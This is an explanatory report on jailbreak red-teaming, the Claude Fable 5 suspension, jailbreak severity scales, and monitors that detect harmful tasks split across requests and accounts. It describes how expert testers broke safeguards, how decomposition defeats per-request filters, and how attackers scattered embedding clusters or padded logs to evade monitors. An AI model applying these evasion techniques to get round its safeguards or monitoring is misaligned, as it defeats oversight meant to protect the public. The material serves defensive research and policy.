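The advice is sensible, but FAR.AI didn't test it. It based the recommendations on what companies have published and its own experience of attacking models, not on an experiment that added one defence at a time. Because the four systems differ in many ways, comparing them can't establish which defence made the difference. The seven-layer study found that a defence can seem useful in theory but add almost nothing when combined with others.

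### What the UK institute's experts found

The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation. "We try really hard to get the answers out," Xander Davies says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, and the institute isn't interested in a single rude or careless reply.

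OpenAI confirms in its GPT-5.6 system card, dated 9 July 2026, that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing up to then. The institute reported its findings, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute attacked them again. Some of the jailbreaks worked in long tasks where the model acted as an agent, including finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cybersecurity.

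OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. It says it generally reproduces, fixes and retests whatever testers report, but it doesn't say that the institute checked these particular fixes. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Fixing each reported jailbreak is worth doing, but new ones succeeded in every round of testing, which suggests that the fixes didn't cover the whole underlying weakness.

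Tests with fixed attacks and tests by expert attackers also gave different results for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, experts took six hours to develop the jailbreak, and a configuration problem then kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 with 1,500 fixed attacks in the week of 29 June, and none was universal.

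Six hours is a short time to find a jailbreak, but it used to take much less. The institute has reported that the expert effort needed rose about 40-fold between two models. Ten minutes multiplied by 40 is 6 hours 40 minutes, which is consistent with the rise from minutes to several hours reported in Computer Weekly. These times show that developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find without making them impossible, but they don't form a precise trend because the models, the subjects and the testers' access varied.

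### Why the experts succeeded where the fixed attacks failed

The two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol differed in several ways at once.

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 combinations, fixed in advance | Experts who adapt to each result |
| Access | The ordinary developer interface | Internal policies, the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier results |
| Harmful tasks | Written answers in five domains | Cyberattacks, including long agent tasks |
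| Timing | The week after the system card | Rounds before launch, with fixes in between |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | Some in every round |

The most basic difference is that experts can learn from failure. Suppose the quiz company tests its chatbot with 1,500 prepared ways of asking for tonight's answer. If the chatbot refuses them all, the company knows that those 1,500 don't work. But a contestant who is refused can look at what the chatbot did answer, guess which words caused the refusal and ask differently. After 20 attempts, the contestant may be asking something that nobody would have put on the list.

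The institute's testers also had much better feedback than a contestant would, as they did when testing Anthropic's classifiers. At OpenAI, they could follow the reasoning of the model that made the final decision. In an earlier collaboration on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and switched off certain protections and account enforcement so that testers could examine one part at a time.

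An outsider would therefore probably need longer than the institute did. Nobody has published a test in which equally skilled teams attacked the same system with and without privileged access, so we don't know how much longer. Such access lets a company find weaknesses in weeks that a patient attacker might find in months, and a tester who knows why an attack worked can help to block other attacks as well.

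Timing may also explain some of the difference. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had responded to findings from the institute, four private red-teaming companies and its own searches. The institute had attacked versions that did not yet have all of those fixes. But the fixes can't explain the whole difference, since the institute expected to find similar jailbreaks in the improved system.

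The difference in tasks seems less likely to explain the different results. A jailbreak for an agent has to keep working through dozens or hundreds of steps, and OpenAI argues that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak at each step would face rapidly rising costs and worse results. The institute's task was in this respect harder than getting a written answer, and its experts still succeeded. They also didn't use an easier definition of "universal", at least for GPT-5.5, where their jailbreak worked on all of the requests. FAR.AI required success on only 75% of a different set.

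A large amount of computing makes up for the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks only if the search itself adapts. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, equal to about 80 years on a single A100, an older AI chip. With blocking switched off and the best jailbreak from these searches applied, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It solved 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none.

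The fall from 10% to zero shows that OpenAI stopped the best attack it had found in its own testing. It doesn't show how the safeguards would do against UK AISI's attacks, for which OpenAI gives no such figure. UK AISI has also automated searches for universal jailbreaks, but these searches produce many blocked attempts, which a company can detect.

### Dollars and hours as measures of safety

Dollars and expert hours are both more informative than a plain pass or fail, because they show progress even while every model remains breakable. FAR.AI's dollar figures measure how rare successful attacks are in a known collection, and they allow a fair comparison between companies because every model faces the same attacks. The institute's hours measure how long a skilled person needs to find a weakness that may be in no collection, but that time depends on the person. Testers who have broken three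 earlier versions start with a good idea of where to look, so a fourth version that takes them just as long may be considerably stronger.

The two results aren't directly comparable. If an expert charged $200 an hour, six hours would cost $1,200, far less than the $14,000 minimum that FAR.AI's method gives for a model it can't break. But the $14,000 is the minimum average cost of a random search with FAR.AI's blocks, and the $1,200 leaves out the years the expert spent learning the work and the special access that OpenAI provided.

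Neither measure includes the risk of getting caught. A real attacker who lost an account to OpenAI's reviews would lose time and money, so a company could make attacks slower and more expensive without making any jailbreak harder to write. A realistic attacker has no inside information but has time, several accounts and something to lose. The total time and money such an attacker would spend or lose would best describe the danger, but neither test estimated it.

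A company that could run only one test would learn more from the experts, who found problems that the fixed attacks missed. But fixed attacks are cheap enough to repeat after every change, and they were enough to show that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable. Paying experts to look for subtle weaknesses makes little sense when a system fails against random combinations of public techniques.

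### Newer models

OpenAI put much of its later effort into the model's own refusals. It reports that, in tests with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 10.3% of the prompts about severe biological harm, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 98.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is surprisingly low, given that FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak for it. The score is low partly because the prompts were chosen for their success against earlier models. But it also suggests that the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol provided much of the protection, and that the model would have been much easier to jailbreak without them.

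SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with their safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra's system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. These figures depend on which requests each system is meant to refuse as well as how well it resists attack.

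OpenAI tried the cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported earlier again on GPT-6 Astra. None produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop such attacks, and the company says it has put fixes in place and is still testing those fixes. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to get forbidden help without reducing the model's abilities.

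OpenAI's account of this red-teaming includes no jailbreak test by the UK institute, although the institute examined how well GPT-6 Astra might evade monitoring. The institute's list of red-team posts, up to 23 November 2026, has no jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 either. The institute may have done such tests without publishing them. Until it publishes one, the evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists expert attackers comes mainly from OpenAI and the companies it works with. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported fixing everything its four private testing companies found, but the institute still expected to find more.

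## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Tests like these estimate how hard a jailbreak is to find, but they don't determine how to respond once someone finds one. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed so sharply about the right response that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, went offline for nearly three weeks.

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It therefore gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations look for and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strictest filters Anthropic had ever used.

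Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had attacked those filters for thousands of hours before the launch and found no universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

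Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 give information about software flaws that it should have withheld, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

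An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the government's request. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it seems unlikely that Amazon wanted to harm the company.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat.

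At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, used a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and found that the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

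### How bad was the bypass?

Officials held that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities and that Anthropic hadn't taken it seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, called the issue serious but easy to resolve, and wrote that it was up to Anthropic to act.

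Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. On 12 June, it said that the government had provided only verbal evidence and that the demonstration the company had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then, Anthropic had given the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write that code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

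These comparisons come only from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in returning the model to sale. The closest thing to an outside check is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, its founder, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In an interview that Willison (2026) quotes, she said that Anthropic wasn't paying her for this. She judged that the model had done ordinary defensive work. The bypass exploited an overlap between attack and defense that no filter can remove, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

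About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. Their support is weak evidence about the bypass, since Moussouris acknowledges that colleagues who agreed hadn't read the report. The signatories also argued that models of the Mythos class are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model.

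The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what the researchers had obtained, which seems to have been very little. Officials could accept that and still worry about what else might get through, since the filter had failed within days and the model behind it was unusually dangerous. Comparisons with weaker models don't address that worry. But a failure on a borderline request is weak evidence that the filter would also fail on a clearly dangerous one, and Lutnick's letter contained no evidence that anyone had made it do so. Herrera and Nolan mention press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

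The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the National Security Agency had reportedly pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." He also said that no other departments had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

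Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had said in published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

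### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the bypass reached nothing dangerous depends partly on how it sets its filters. They let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these deliberate extra refusals the safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing this would annoy users.

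Suppose the quiz company's filter blocks every question about Spain, although only a few facts about Spanish novelists would spoil the game. A contestant who gets a question about paella past the filter learns nothing that would spoil the game. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, because the answer lies inside the margin of harmless questions that the filter also blocks. A contestant who obtains the name Cervantes has a narrow harmful jailbreak, which reveals something the company wanted to protect, but only for one question. A technique that obtains every answer, every night, is a universal jailbreak.

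A wider margin means an attacker has to get further past its edge before reaching anything harmful. The margin works best against small changes of wording that move a request just over the line. A disguise that makes a dangerous request look harmless, such as a request for a recipe, would pass the margin and everything behind it at once. Anthropic therefore also relies on refusal training and later review of misuse, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

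Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. The rules it published in July for the cybersecurity filters make this mostly plausible. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block many as a margin |
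| Benign use | Repairing flaws that somebody has already identified | Allow |

Finding known, simple flaws belongs in the bottom half of the table. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to place, because Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic replies that every other model it tested could write the same code. That is a good reason to think the code did little harm, but under Anthropic's rules, the filter should probably have stopped it.

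### A new classifier and a weaker model

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. In its announcement, Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

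The 99% block rate applies only to one technique, which the developers knew about in advance. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and the high block rate counts against this. Moussouris also predicted that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, which the extra false alarms support.

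When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer, though it may not be as good. A false alarm therefore does less harm than a refusal would, so Anthropic can set a wider safety margin. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the filter blocked its author's request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and Opus 4.8 took over.

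According to Anthropic's own tests, however, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5, so passing a suspicious request to Opus 4.8 won't necessarily keep that information from an attacker. The arrangement makes sense only if the aim is to withhold abilities that Fable 5 has and weaker models lack. Anthropic maintained throughout that this was the aim, which is narrower than preventing all help with finding flaws.

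### The government lifts the controls

The models returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the public statement in which Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion here means that controlled technology ends up with people who shouldn't have it. The word "now" is consistent with either side's account. The new classifier may have removed a real danger, or officials may have concluded that the danger had been small all along.

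According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic offered officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing them. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. Both companies wanted a predictable procedure to replace this kind of negotiation.

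### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of such a procedure would be an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

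- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that exposes only a single flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0.

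The assessor adds the scores and converts the sum to a level. But if the capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Two invented jailbreaks serve as an example. Jailbreak A helps people find flaws that free scanning programs already find. It works on the first attempt on many kinds of software, and anyone can look it up online. In several kinds of software, Jailbreak B helps people find flaws that otherwise only the best experts could find. But it takes a skilled user many attempts, and its discoverers spent months developing it and have told only Anthropic. The top score for capability gain is 4, and the example assumes the same maximum for the other three scores.

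| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 8 |
| Result | CJS-0, because the capability gain is 0 | Above CJS-0, based on the sum of 8 |

Without the special rule for zero, A would outrank B, even though A gives attackers nothing new. Adding scores suits a scale on which each level is several times worse than the last, because each extra point then represents a multiplication of the risk. If each point doubled the risk, scores of 4 and 3 would multiply it by 2⁴ × 2³ = 2⁷, or 128. But a score of 0 would multiply the risk by 1, not 0, so a worthless jailbreak could still get a high total from the other three scores.

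The rule solves that problem but makes the ranking sensitive to a small change in one score. If an assessor decides that A is slightly better than the free programs and gives it 1 for capability gain, its sum jumps to 13 and it outranks B after all. If somebody leaks B, its discoverability rises from 0 to 4 and its sum from 8 to 12, although the model hasn't changed.

Amazon's bypass lies close to this edge. If Anthropic's tests are right, the capability gain was 0 and the bypass was CJS-0. If officials were right that the bypass gave attackers something new, its level could have been much higher, because by Moussouris's account the researchers had made the kind of request that defenders make every day. The scale wouldn't have ended the argument in June, but would have narrowed it to whether other available models could do the same work, which an independent laboratory could test in days.

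### What the scale leaves to judgement

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable, but when one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe, although the public is no safer. Somebody also has to decide when a tool counts as widely available.

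Assessors can raise the level above the calculated one, but they can't lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak produces one exceptionally dangerous result, when the developer can't fix it soon, or when it becomes worse in combination with others. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's easier examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a textbook demonstration of a common flaw is CJS-0. Most disputes will probably concern cases between these two.

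Resilient Cyber objects that the scale ignores where a model is in use. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The essay draws on the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 rating of software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. US federal agencies long set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, until a directive replaced the scores with a method that considers more of the circumstances, such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. A severity score is useful for describing a jailbreak, but it isn't enough to determine the response.

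Like Anthropic's scale, the one CNAS proposes considers breadth, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, and how many people can obtain it. It replaces ease of weaponisation with depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agent task. Depth seems worth adding to Anthropic's scale, because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is of limited use for a cyberattack with dozens of steps. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. In June, that would have given officials evidence from a source other than Amazon or Anthropic.

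Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the severity scale but point out that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to make them look minor. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and they want an outside organisation to eventually take over the grading. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, but according to the article, developers still dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes.

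Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for people to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies and can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons pays researchers but forbids them to publish without permission, even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the cyber programme is more open because the government put pressure on Anthropic over cyberattacks, not because cyberattacks are the greater danger. They would like the weapons programme to be just as open and still pay researchers.

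In November, after the dispute had ended, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common, CVSS-style scale for rating jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so companies are still writing the rules for rating jailbreaks of their own models.

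## Tasks split across requests and accounts, and monitors that connect them

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers gave Claude small, separate technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate in isolation. The method was largely decomposition, although the attackers also lied about who they were.

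The campaign went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection. At its peak, the attackers' software sent thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could have matched. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the operation's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and shared what it learned with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect such campaigns earlier. Earlier detection matters because some of the intrusions had already succeeded. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it would have missed any work the attackers gave to another company's model.

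### How harmless the pieces look

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how well decomposition hides a harmful aim. Its test, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for AI agents in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a chat service. The tasks include fraud, data theft and tampering with audit records. A language model divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

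Three filters then judged each subtask separately. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classified 97.3% of them as harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and IBM's Granite Guardian 97.0%. A person who checked a sample of 150 subtasks agreed with the filters in 95% to 99% of cases. The filters were mostly right that the subtasks were harmless on their own, so a better filter that also judged them separately would give much the same answers.

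Flagging 3% of subtasks is slightly more useful than it sounds, because an attacker has to get every subtask through. If the flags were independent, a task with six subtasks would trigger at least one with probability 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%, so about five attacks in six would still raise no flag.

Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the tasks to seven AI agents. They erased the conversation after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each one. Six of the agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole. When the tasks were divided, these six refused at least one subtask in only 5.5% to 17% of them. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, but 43% to 68% of the divided ones. When an agent failed at a divided task, it was usually because it couldn't do the work, not because it refused.

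An attacker could avoid all refusals by using a small open model without safety training. But one such model, tested on the undivided tasks, refused none and completed none. For tasks this hard, the attacker needs a capable model, which gives the companies that run such models a chance to notice the attack. However, the tests covered only one simulated company, and two kinds of crime account for nearly half of the tasks.

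Dividing a task changes both the wording of the requests and what the model can see. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) separated these effects by giving nine models the same pieces in three ways. When one prompt contained all the pieces, 18.7% of attempts succeeded. Spreading them over several turns of one conversation raised this to 26%, and using a new session for each piece raised it to 37.4%. Since the pieces stayed the same, the rise came from the model seeing fewer of them at once. Two of the nine models were no easier to misuse this way, and the study covered only two harmful tasks.

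### Monitors for one conversation or one account

If all the pieces are in one conversation, a monitor can read them together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that such monitors recognise divided tasks well but have trouble identifying when the harm begins. One monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of the harmful ones while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones, a false alarm rate far higher than a company would accept. The paper counted a flag as well timed only if it came after the agent's first harmful action and no later than the completion of the attacker's goal. By that standard, the same monitor succeeded in at most 17% of cases, and the best monitor in about half.

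Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early. Many of them were for preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves, so a monitor that flags such steps might also flag an innocent user who takes them for a harmless purpose.

A stateful monitor connects separate conversations by judging each request using a record of earlier ones. Isak and Dressman's version, called Magnet, keeps one record for each account. Experts first list the components an attack would need. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's replies and marks which of these components they supplied. The account's record combines the results from all its sessions, and the monitor flags the account when the record contains enough of the components for any one attack.

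The quiz company's secret question asks for the Spanish novelist who died in the same year as Shakespeare. A contestant could work out the answer from three facts: the year of Shakespeare's death, the names of Spanish novelists of the time, and the year of Cervantes's death. Each session's record has a 1 for each fact the session supplied and a 0 for each it didn't. Three sessions on one account might give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The combined record is (1, 1, 1), so the account has all three facts. More questions about the year of Shakespeare's death, or about an unrelated subject such as football, would not change the combined record.

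In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6%. Nearly all the alarms from both were correct. Another monitor read only the 20 most suspicious messages across all of an account's sessions and caught 72.0%, but an attacker could fill those 20 places with copies of one message. Repeating a session's messages 25 times reduced this monitor's detection rate from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's from 73% to 66%.

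Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and it is designed for an attacker who stays on one account. If the contestant used three accounts, each account's record would contain only one of the three components. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by things that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods, devices and internet addresses, but they didn't test this.

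### Looking for patterns across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that doesn't need to know which accounts belong together. It looks for requests that resemble one another, on the theory that the parts of one attack share traces of its aim even when the attacker disguises them. For every request, it follows these steps:

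1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another program turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, which is a group of similar conversations from any account. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
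4. The cluster keeps its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, in order of their scores. The system adds up the highest few.
5. If that sum is above a threshold, or if the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together. It then decides whether to allow the new request.

In the third step, the system compares a request's embedding with a cluster's centre by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products. Real embeddings have many numbers, but this example uses two. If a request's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and a cluster's centre is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For a cluster centred on (−0.8, 0.6), it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the request joins the first cluster.

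The method is fast enough for live use because it compares each request with clusters of conversations instead of individual ones. If a service had a million stored conversations in 2,000 clusters, each new request would need 2,000 comparisons instead of a million.

The contestant's three questions show how moderate scores can add up. Suppose the quiz company reviews any single request that scores 0.7 or more. It also reviews any cluster whose three highest scores are each at least 0.3 and add up to more than 1.2. All the numbers are invented.

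| Request | Account | Score | Sum of the three highest | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: When did Shakespeare die? | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| Which play did Shakespeare write last? | 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | No |
| B: Who were the leading Spanish novelists of Shakespeare's time? | 3 | 0.45 | 0.85 | No |
| C: When did Cervantes die? | 4 | 0.50 | 1.30 | Yes |

None of the four requests comes near 0.7, so a monitor that scored each one alone would allow them all. The question about Shakespeare's last play joins the same cluster because of its subject, but by the end its score is no longer part of the sum, which includes only the highest scores. If the system added every score, 30 harmless questions scoring 0.05 each would total 1.5 and trigger a review.

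The review doesn't automatically lead to a refusal. The language model might conclude that the three questions fit tonight's secret answer too well, or that a school has assigned homework on Cervantes. Under its instructions, a pattern across several sessions counts as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

### What the cross-account monitor caught

The researchers tested the monitor on attacks that split hard cybersecurity exercises among separate accounts. They hid the attacks among harmless conversations, most of them by programming agents, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack by AI agents.

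| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Earlier detection matters in a cyberattack because the last steps usually do the most damage. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, because only a small share go to the language model that reads across accounts.

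Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the ordinary monitor persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show the narrowing clearly, because the false-positive rates differ between the two settings. Even the harder test was easier than the conditions a large service could face, since such a service could easily have many thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one.

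False alarms are a more immediate obstacle. At the setting with the earlier detections, the stateful monitor refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor would have had to do so in 9.0% to catch as many attacks. Anthropic's finished classifiers flagged only 0.05% of queries, but the two figures measure different things, and Brown and colleagues used a strict policy that banned ordinary security exercises. Even so, a company would have to lower the false alarm rate a great deal before using this monitor on all its customers, and would then catch fewer attacks.

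Six people also spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, making more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user accounts. They could see its scores and clusters, and they found that different wording could scatter the parts of one attack among neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. This obfuscation targets the embedding instead of the filter. The researchers responded by letting the monitor draw on several related clusters. They also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious entries.

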